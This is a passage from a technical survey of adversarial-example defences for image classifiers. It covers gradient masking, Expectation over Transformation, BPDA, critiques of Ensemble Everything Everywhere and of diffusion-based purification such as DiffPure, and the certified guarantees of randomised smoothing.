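Some defences resize, crop or add noise to each image at random. The gradient then depends on the random draw, and a change that fools the model on one draw may fail on the next. The attacker is assumed to know how the system makes its random choices but not what the next one will be.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws t₁, …, tₖ:

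∇ₓ E[g(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ g(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ g(tᵢ(x))

At each step of the attack, the attacker applies the random preprocessing to the current image k times, computes a gradient each time, and moves in the average direction. Making new random draws at every step prevents the attack from depending on a few lucky ones.

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, but random preprocessing adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. Computation grows in proportion to the number of draws, so a tester with limited computing power may stop averaging too soon and conclude that the defence works.

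If the preprocessing is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA on each random draw and average the resulting gradients.

### Very deep computation

Some defences clean an image by running a neural network many times, with each output becoming the next input. To differentiate the whole process, software multiplies the slopes of all the stages. If 50 stages each have a slope of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵, too small to guide an attack. If each has a slope of 1.5, the product is over 600 million, and tiny numerical errors can dominate the result.

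BPDA can help here as well, by skipping the long calculation in the backward pass. Another solution is to search only among images that the cleaning step would leave alone. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function whose outputs satisfy

t(h(z)) = h(z)

and then searches over z. Since the cleaning step doesn't change these images, the attacker can ignore it and compute g(h(z)) directly.

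Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended model. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have passed these images on unchanged. The real one searches imperfectly, so it altered them and the attack failed. Such an error is a poor basis for security, and a second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55%.

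### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on misleading gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

The attack budget for the five results in the table is an ℓ∞ change of 0.031 (about 8/255), except for the input transformations, which use an ℓ2 limit from the defence's own evaluation.

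| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a generative cleaning step | CIFAR10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, position k contains a 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to make the network less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to linearity. They knew ordinary gradient attacks would fail on ones and zeros, so they designed an attack specifically for the encoding, which reduced accuracy only to 50%. The BPDA attack replaced each jump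 from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 1% with half the perturbation budget.

Adding adversarial training made thermometer encoding look much stronger, with 80% accuracy, but the training used the same weak attack as the test. The network had learned to resist that attack and had little protection against a better one. Under the new attack its accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% for ordinary adversarial training without the encoding, so an engineer who relied on the earlier test would have chosen the less robust defence.

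The second defence in the study included five transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG, and both against the last two. Even against the strongest transformation, at the smallest budget in the defence's own evaluation, they reduced accuracy to 0% and made the model give every image the wrong label they had chosen. The defence's designers had attributed much of its strength to attackers not knowing its random choices.

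Random resizing enlarged a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330, then placed it at a random position in a 331×331 frame, which allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence's designers had attacked a small fixed set of combinations at once, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the model had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible, but expectation over transformation (EOT) can estimate the average gradient from a sample of combinations at each step. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

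Two other defences failed for simpler reasons. One switched off random parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only against a one-step attack that used a single random draw. An attack that averaged ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. The other, which its designers had not intended as a defence, was a detection measure based on distances between an image's internal features and those of its neighbours. Adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence passed as normal 97% of the time, almost as often as clean images, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

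Both defences that did not depend on misleading gradients used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that either had claimed.

These results are several years old and concern particular designs, so they don't prove that preprocessing can never help. They do show that an "adaptive" test can be too weak, because all nine groups had argued that their defences resisted attackers who knew about them. Athalye and colleagues also rejected the idea that a defence is robust if attacks on it are slow, since an adversarial example that takes ten seconds to find instead of one still exists.

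### Counting what a broken defence leaves behind

An attacker needs only one adversarial example per image, so a defence that removes 99% of the adversarial examples around every image gets the same robust accuracy as one that removes none. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) tried to measure how many remain.

For an ℓ∞ budget, their method starts from a random change that moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image up or down by the full budget. It then lets an attack reverse some of those moves, in a random order, and records how many values the attack must be allowed to change before the model makes a mistake. The average, which they call sparsity, is high when adversarial examples are rare. For an ℓ2 budget, they measure the angle, in radians, by which the attack must turn away from a random direction.

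| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 sparsity (angle) | ℓ∞ sparsity (values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Fewer colours | 87.8% | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| Smoothing | 74% | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| Fewer colours and smoothing | 74.5% | 0.174 | 86.6 |

A strong attack reduced robust accuracy to 0% in every row of the table. Under the ℓ2 budget, no preprocessing step made adversarial examples rarer, and smoothing seems to have made them more common. Under the ℓ∞ budget, JPEG compression and smoothing removed some adversarial examples.

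If adversarial examples were scattered at random, each additional unit of sparsity would halve their number, so JPEG's ℓ∞ gain of 24.1 would make them about 18 million times rarer. About 2²⁹⁹¹ of the 2³⁰⁷² possible ℓ∞ changes would still fool the model. Real adversarial examples cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Olivier and Raj therefore argue that masking doesn't explain all of the protection these defences appear to give. This is plausible for the ℓ∞ results, and a partial effect might matter against an attacker who can make only certain kinds of change. But their method relies on PGD, with smooth approximations of the preprocessing. If those approximations made the search less effective, adversarial examples would seem rarer than they are.

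### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A more recent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), combines randomness with an unusual decision rule. Its preprocessing, inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye, makes four versions of a 32×32 image, which are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds random noise, shifts each version by up to three pixels, varies the contrast and colour slightly, and enlarges the smaller versions to the original size. The network receives all four as a single stack.

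The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final layer often left the earlier ones correct. An image of a dog altered to look like a car still resembled a dog to the middle of the network. They combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest class score from all its scores, so that a layer with large numbers can't dominate.
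2. For each class, subtract the highest of the resulting scores that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, take a middle-ranking score, such as the median or the third highest, instead of the average.

Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 9), and the third has been fooled. Simple averaging gives 1.67 for "cat" and 3.67 for "dog", so the fooled layer determines the answer. After the first step, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−9, 0). The second step changes nothing because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the answer is "cat".

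This also makes the gradient less informative. The median score for "dog" depends only on the second layer, so a small change to the third layer's scores has no effect on it. An attacker who follows the gradient changes one layer's score until another layer's score becomes the median, and then the gradient changes direction.

Without adversarial training, the strongest version of the defence reportedly reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best previous results were 73.7% and 42.7%. The test used the version of AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) meant for randomised defences, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

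In the same results, the strongest version's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 37% after the attacks had run, but the reported robust accuracy was 48%. The higher figure seems to come from classifying the finished images again with new random noise. The 11-point gap suggests that many of the attack's changes worked only with some draws of the noise. This matters in practice because an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly needs only one draw that works.

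Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reasons to think the robustness was real. When they let an attack make large changes, the images turned into recognisable pictures of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise. They also replaced the middle-ranking score with a plain average in a CIFAR-100 model that had received some adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 58% to 39%, and they argued that it would have fallen further if the robustness had come from gradient masking. But the model with the plain average still had random inputs and the two subtraction steps, so its gradients could have been misleading too.

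### Breaking the ensemble

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) argued that both the randomness and CrossMax were masking the gradient. One piece of evidence was a unit test, which alters a model so that an adversarial example is known to exist and then checks whether the attack can find it. The attack passed only 60% of the time, so its failure to find an adversarial example for the original model can't show that none exists.

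The critique then strengthened the attack in stages, first removing CrossMax from the search, then using EOT to average over the random inputs, and finally adding other refinements. In the corrected evaluation, robust accuracy fell from 61.8% to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100. About four-fifths of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 and seven-tenths on CIFAR-100 therefore depended on the weaker attack.

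It's unclear how much of this was due to CrossMax and how much to the random inputs. Removing CrossMax and averaging over the noise were separate stages, but the last stage combined more averaging with other changes, so their effects can't be separated. The order also matters, because if both components hide the gradient, removing only one may have little effect, and whichever is removed second will seem responsible for most of the masking.

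The recognisable pictures turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. They show that some gradients point towards changes that make sense to people, but an attacker can use any change within the perturbation budget.

### A mistake in the critique

The first version of the critique, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the critique's attack had exceeded the perturbation budget.

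The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. The code correctly kept the image within 8/255 of where each round started, but each new round started from the previous round's altered image. When Fort ran it, the total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.

No classifier could withstand a change of 128/255 per pixel, because that is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey square. Measuring the distance between each final image and its original would have exposed the error immediately.

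Fort found the problem when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code. Jie Zhang, the critique's first author, confirmed it in December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The 11% and 14% figures come from the corrected version of February 2025. The correction changed the conclusion from almost no robustness to a little, which still did not support the original claim.

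Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of its network, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The critique's figure of 14% came from attacking a simpler demonstration version, so it doesn't contradict his. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and even 20% is less than half of the original 48%.

He also objected that some successful attacks may not be failures of the model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images with a short list of possible classes. People mostly chose the same wrong answers as the model, such as "road" for a picture of a house. If a change makes people see a road, it is hard to count the same answer from the classifier as a failure. But two images and a limited choice of answers can't show how often this happens. CIFAR images are also only 32 pixels wide, which makes them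 easy to confuse.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect misleading gradients, because a well-functioning attack should not produce them.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably become stuck.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access. The second attacker could ignore the extra information and copy the first. Images made to fool a different network reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack left it at 80%.
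- An attack with no limit on its changes fails on some images. Such an attacker can replace the whole picture with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random changes within the budget fool the model where a gradient attack does not. A gradient should be a better guide than chance. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks. Every change allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, and many new ones become available.

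The third sign appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on paper ballots. With a budget of 255/255, which allows any change, one iterative attack still left a standard network with 16% accuracy. Every iterative attack in that comparison had the same kind of problem when it used cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the cross-entropy gradient can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so masking can occur without any defensive preprocessing. The researchers responded by refining one of the attacks.

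Another check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and reconstructs images with a neural network called Hyperprior. The noise worked about as well as the gradient, which suggests that the gradient contained almost no useful information and that the apparent robustness came from masking.

*Keep It Real* also argues that if a model fails at large budgets, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be genuine. But failure at large budgets is weak evidence of this, because adversarial examples become more common as the budget grows. A poor search may find one by chance at a large budget and still miss all of those at a small one. In the two-pixel example, PGD from a random starting point would often succeed against (0.6, 0.3) with a budget of 0.5, although the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

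A defence that shows none of the five signs isn't necessarily robust either. Testers also can't use the signs to tell masking from a badly tuned attack, such as the one with default settings in Sitawarin and colleagues' JPEG test. In either case, the tester needs a better attack before reporting a robust accuracy.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, reports that no single procedure yet handles masking across fixed defences, random defences, models that combine several kinds of input, and systems that act on their own. It also describes incorrect gradients in defences that clean images with diffusion models, and masking caused by training settings.

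## Do generative models that clean the input protect the classifier?

Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018, Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, cleaned images with generative models, which learn from many examples to produce new ones. Researchers kept pursuing this approach because generative models kept improving, the operator doesn't have to retrain the classifier, and the cleaner isn't tied to one kind of attack, whereas adversarial training largely is. Most recent work uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

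### Adding noise and taking it away

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to clean pictures in many small steps and teach a network to predict the noise at each stage. The model can then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence called DiffPure, which starts partway through this process:

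1. Mix the input x with random noise z.
2. Run the denoising network step by step until no noise should remain. Each step also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step follows the formula

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. For CIFAR10, DiffPure typically goes a tenth of the way to pure noise, or 100 of 1,000 steps, which makes α about 0.90. The picture then has a weight of 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 moves a pixel by at most 0.063 on that scale, so the noise on any single pixel is typically about five times as large as the attack.

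Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but their theorem doesn't establish how close they are after 100 steps. An attack that changes all 3,072 image values by the full budget has an ℓ2 size of about 3.3 after the image is mixed with noise, while the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.32. Someone who knew the attack's pattern could therefore easily find it in the noisy image. The defence depends on the denoiser removing that pattern along with the noise, and an attacker can search for patterns that the denoiser keeps.

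The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without erasing the image's content. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the noise on CIFAR10 from 30 to 300 steps. As the noise increased, accuracy on unaltered images fell, while accuracy on attacked images rose until about 200 steps and then fell. At 300 steps, the image is multiplied by 0.63 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.78, so the denoiser has to generate much of the detail.

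The rise in robust accuracy may come partly from weaker attacks in the test rather than better protection. *DiffAttack* (2023) also found that a moderate amount of noise worked best, but pointed out that attackers can compute gradients more easily when the denoising process is short. Adding more noise lengthens that process, which makes the gradients harder to compute.

### Gradients through a hundred networks

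Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR10 images with AutoAttack, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. At a budget of 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, the corresponding figures were 40.93% and 37.89%.

DiffPure's advantage looked even larger against unfamiliar attacks. In a separate CIFAR10 test, a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes had 19.2% robust accuracy against an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, and 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the image. DiffPure had 70.9% and 55.0% against the same two attacks.

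These tests needed a gradient through the whole denoising process. Software normally computes a gradient by keeping every layer's intermediate results in memory, and 100 denoising steps mean 100 passes through a large network. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to reconstruct the intermediate images in reverse and computes the gradient along the way. This keeps memory use constant, but numerical errors in the reconstruction can make the gradient inaccurate.

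Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shortened process that removes the same total amount of noise in a few large steps, and computed the gradient through those steps. They still tested the finished images against the full defence. With PGD and EOT, this change alone reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with the same gradients left robust accuracy at 63.60%.

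Later tests removed the approximation by using a technique called checkpointing. The software stores only the image and the random noise at each step, then recomputes the network's internal results one step at a time as it works backwards. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing to attack DiffPure, as did Du, Hill and Cai (2026) in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. In a test on a different purifier, Du, Hill and Cai found that it roughly doubled the computing time while keeping memory constant. The table shows how DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR10 changed, with a budget of 8/255.

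| Test | How the attacker computed gradients | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | PGD or AutoAttack, whichever was stronger | 81.45% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Exact, by checkpointing | PGD with EOT | 45.83% |
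| Du and colleagues | Exact, by checkpointing | PGD with EOT | 41.76% |

Exact gradients added little here. Du and colleagues used 510 images, which gives a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points, so the last three figures may hardly differ. The gap was wider on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 38.71% and Du and colleagues measured 22%. However, Du and colleagues used only 100 images and ran the attack for 50 steps instead of 20, so better gradients may not explain the whole difference.

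Inexact gradients can hide much more of a defense's vulnerability when the cleaning process is longer. Du and colleagues also attacked an energy-based model, a different kind of generative model, which cleaned each image in 1,500 steps. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 6.08% when they used the exact gradient, compared with 54.9% in an earlier test with BPDA.

### Why BPDA works on JPEG but not on diffusion

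In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined when BPDA's usual approximation, that cleaning leaves the image unchanged, is reasonable. Blurring and JPEG compression largely preserve an image's structure, so a gradient computed at the cleaned image is still useful at the original. A diffusion model makes larger, structured changes even to an image that hasn't been attacked, so the gradient may point the wrong way.

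They attacked 500 photographs from an ImageNet-style collection with a budget of 4/255. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the cleaning step under test, so it substituted a diffusion model with only three denoising steps. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Cleaning step | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | Gradient through the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
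| Local averaging | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| SSNI, another diffusion method | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

BPDA did poorly against DiffPure but much better against SSNI, so knowing that a defence uses diffusion isn't enough to predict how badly BPDA will fail. The figures also don't measure how weak each defence can be, because the attacker never optimised directly against the defence.

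A weak test can hide a harmful design choice as well as inflate a score. The GDMP defence adds guidance, which steers the denoiser towards an output that resembles the input. Lee and Kim compared a version without guidance to two versions that measured resemblance differently. On CIFAR10, one of the guided versions raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.70% to 93.75%. Under BPDA, all three had robust accuracy between 74% and 76%, so guidance did not seem to reduce robustness. When the attack used gradients through the shortened process, robust accuracy was 38.44% without guidance but only 24.06% and 6.88% with it. Guidance that preserves more of the input probably also preserves more of the attack.

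### One random run is not enough

A diffusion purifier produces a different image each time it runs, so the same adversarial image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. Many tests ran the finished adversarial image through the defence only once. Their results may not apply if the operator averages many runs or the attacker can try again.

Suppose each run is independent and the classifier gives one of two answers:

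| Runs that misclassify the altered image | Correct in a single run | Correct by majority of 51 runs | Attacker succeeds within 10 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 20% | 80% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 60% | 40% | about 7% | over 99.9% |

An image in the second row almost never fools the classifier if the operator takes a majority vote, but it is almost certain to do so at least once if the operator uses single runs and allows ten attempts. For an image in the third row, voting hurts the operator because it turns an unreliable attack into a reliable one. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for a defence that Nie and colleagues already considered too slow for real-time use.

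Single runs also make small tests unreliable. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. Robust accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one run per image and from 55% to 58% with 50. They therefore separate the search for an altered image from the final check, which uses 50 fresh runs.

The separate check can also raise the measured robust accuracy. *DiffAttack* reported 46.88% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and rechecked its saved images with 50 runs each, robust accuracy was 61.57%. They argue that counting an attack as successful as soon as the defense fails on one random run during the search exaggerates the attack's strength. Their argument is right for a pipeline that averages its runs. But an attacker who can submit every intermediate image benefits from each lucky run, so the lower figure may be closer to the risk for a service that allows unlimited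 attempts.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) make the same point about repeated submissions. *DiffBreak* concludes that diffusion purification collapses once a test accounts for randomness and resubmission. It also challenges the usual explanation of the defence, that purification moves an altered image back towards natural ones. According to its proof, a gradient attack mainly targets the diffusion model and makes it produce the adversarial image.

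*DiffBreak* also includes a low-frequency attack, which makes broad, smooth changes that a denoiser is less likely to treat as noise. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR10. That result isn't directly comparable with the 41.76%, because the attack limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, not how much each pixel changes. The purifier proposed in *TARO* remained substantially more robust against the same attack. It also withstood altered images made for the DiffPure version, but that is an easier test because those images targeted another defence.

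### Attack cost as protection

Exact attacks take a lot of computation. Du and colleagues write that 100 attack steps can take several days against some of these purifiers, so an operator might hope that few attackers would try them.

The attack through a three-step substitute took 2.3 minutes per image and fooled DiffPure on 63.6% of photographs without querying it. The attacker did need a suitable substitute. Images optimised against local averaging defeated it every time but fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a weak cleaner lets through many patterns that a stronger one removes, so an attack built on the weak cleaner wastes its budget on them.

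Keeping the purifier private therefore offers limited protection if a similar one is public. However, the attacker in this test had the exact classifier that came after the purifier. An attacker who had to guess both would probably succeed less often.

### Cleaners in front of robust classifiers

If purification and adversarial training each help, using both ought to help more. Nie and colleagues reported exactly that on CIFAR10, but they measured it with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim repeated the test with PGD and the shortened process at a budget of 8/255:

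| Adversarially trained classifier | No purifier | 100 noise steps | 200 noise steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues' network | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The purifier lowered the robust accuracy of both classifiers, and the better one lost far more. One possible reason is that the classifier had learned to resist small changes to real photographs, while the purifier gave it reconstructions with missing or invented detail. The earlier test had wrongly shown an increase in robust accuracy, so an operator who relied on it would have ended up with a slower and weaker pipeline.

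Defences that don't use diffusion can have the same problem. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, which adds a learned component meant to pull each input towards a stable, correctly classified point. Without SODEF, the classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% under the adjoint method, but direct gradients showed that it lowered accuracy to 49.28%.

Misleading gradients also make learned compression hard to judge, as with the Hyperprior defence described earlier.

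A purifier also needs suitable training data. Du and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on a food dataset to purify inputs to a CIFAR10 classifier. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.75%, but robust accuracy was only 7.65%. With a model trained on a dataset combining CIFAR10 and ImageNet images, the figures were 90.43% and 37.89%. An operator who checked only accuracy on unaltered images might think the food-trained model was only slightly worse.

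### How much of the protection is real?

Nie and colleagues' results gave an early hint that randomness mattered. When they removed the random noise from the same diffusion model's denoising steps, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR10 images further from the originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. The defence therefore does not work by restoring the original image. Most of the movement came from the random draws made during purification. When Liu and Wei kept these draws fixed and varied only the input, purification shrank a cloud of slightly different images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24.

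This shrinking does protect the classifier. If cleaning reduces every change to a quarter of its size, a budget of 8/255 affects the classifier like one of 2/255. But the attacker can choose changes that shrink less, and Liu and Wei found that changes that turn one plausible picture into another largely survive cleaning.

Liu and Wei then let the attacker use the same random draws as the defence, which makes the defence a fixed function. With 100 noise steps and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR10 was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% for PGD when the draws varied. With 50 steps, which shrink the cloud less, it was 8.6%, and with 10 steps it was 0.1%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) independently ran a similar test, and Liu and Wei give its result as 16.8%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, fixing the draws lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.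 That test used BPDA, which is weak against diffusion, so true robust accuracy could be much lower.

Liu and Wei attribute most of the earlier robustness to gradient masking caused by randomness. The drop from 71.9% to 23.7% overstates the effect of randomness, because other researchers had already reduced DiffPure to between 42% and 47% without knowing the random draws. A fairer estimate divides the original 70.64% on CIFAR10 into three parts. About 29 percentage points disappeared when testers improved the attack and its gradients. Another 18 or so depend on the attacker not knowing the draws. At most 24 points remain when the attacker knows everything, which is better than the near-zero robustness of an ordinary network but far below the 60% or more that adversarial training can reach.

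The hardest question is whether the middle part counts as protection. Liu and Wei found that the direction EOT chooses has a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on a particular draw, and they take this as evidence that EOT is a poor attack. But the correlation could be low even if EOT were perfect, because no single change can match the best attack on every draw. Some images may have no change within the budget that works on most draws. However, *DiffHammer* argues that averaging gradients over all runs weakens the search, so a more selective attack might remove some of the 18 points.

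Unpredictable draws can therefore protect a pipeline that allows an attacker only one attempt, though nobody knows by how much. They protect it less if the attacker can resubmit an image. Fixing the random seed, perhaps so that staff can reproduce past decisions, also removes this protection against anyone who learns the seed.

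## When does preprocessing give protection that holds?

Most of the defences so far looked strong until someone found a better way to search for adversarial examples. Randomised smoothing also preprocesses the input, but its protection is proven to hold against every attack up to a certain size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one:

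1. Make many copies of the input x and add fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Classify each copy.
3. Return the label that most copies receive.

If a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is above one half, no change to x with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.64. For scale, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could turn one black pixel white or shift 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each.

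The proof works because an attack on x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Suppose 90% of the cloud is on the "cat" side. In the worst case, the other 10% lies behind a flat boundary 1.28σ from the cloud's center, and the attack moves the cloud straight toward it. After a move of size d, the share of "cat" copies would be Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 would leave the share at 75%, and it would take a move of 0.64 to bring it down to 50%. With any other arrangement of the classifier's regions, the "cat" share after the same move would be at least as high.

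This argument uses only the shape of the noise and the value of p. The classifier can be a neural network of any size, and it can include rounding or randomness. Its gradients don't matter, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from p alone, because any larger change would fool some classifier with the same p.

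The certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is right. If most copies of a cat photograph get the label "dog", the certificate applies to the wrong label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that get the correct label with a radius of at least a stated size.

### The vote as a threshold

A majority vote is a decision threshold of 50% on the share of votes. A detector can use another threshold τ, and the same argument then guarantees that evasion requires a change of at least

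σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the detector flags 90% of the noisy copies of a malicious image. Lowering τ from 50% to 20% raises the guaranteed minimum from 0.64 to 1.06. For a harmless image with 5% of its noisy copies flagged, the same change lowers the guaranteed minimum for pushing it over the threshold from 0.82 to 0.40. Both minimums change by 0.42, in opposite directions, as with the linear score earlier. Smoothing gives any classifier a score, Φ⁻¹(p), whose slope never exceeds 1/σ, so an operator can calculate in advance how a threshold shift changes the guaranteed minimum.

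### How many copies?

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. The software has to estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence bound, which the true p falls below only with a small probability α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001 and used 100 copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to estimate its share. With σ = 0.5, the radius depends heavily on the number of copies:

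| Copies with the winning label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 90,000 of 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.9 |

When all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. Using a thousand times as many copies raises that radius from 0.75 to 1.9.

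The system abstains if the lower bound is 0.5 or less. It abstains with 60 votes out of 100, because a true share below one half could plausibly produce that result. With 60,000 votes out of 100,000 it can answer, but the radius is only 0.12.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 photographs in the validation set would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, which *RRISE* (2026) cites as a reason to look for faster methods. An operator who only needs a label can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of unaltered photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

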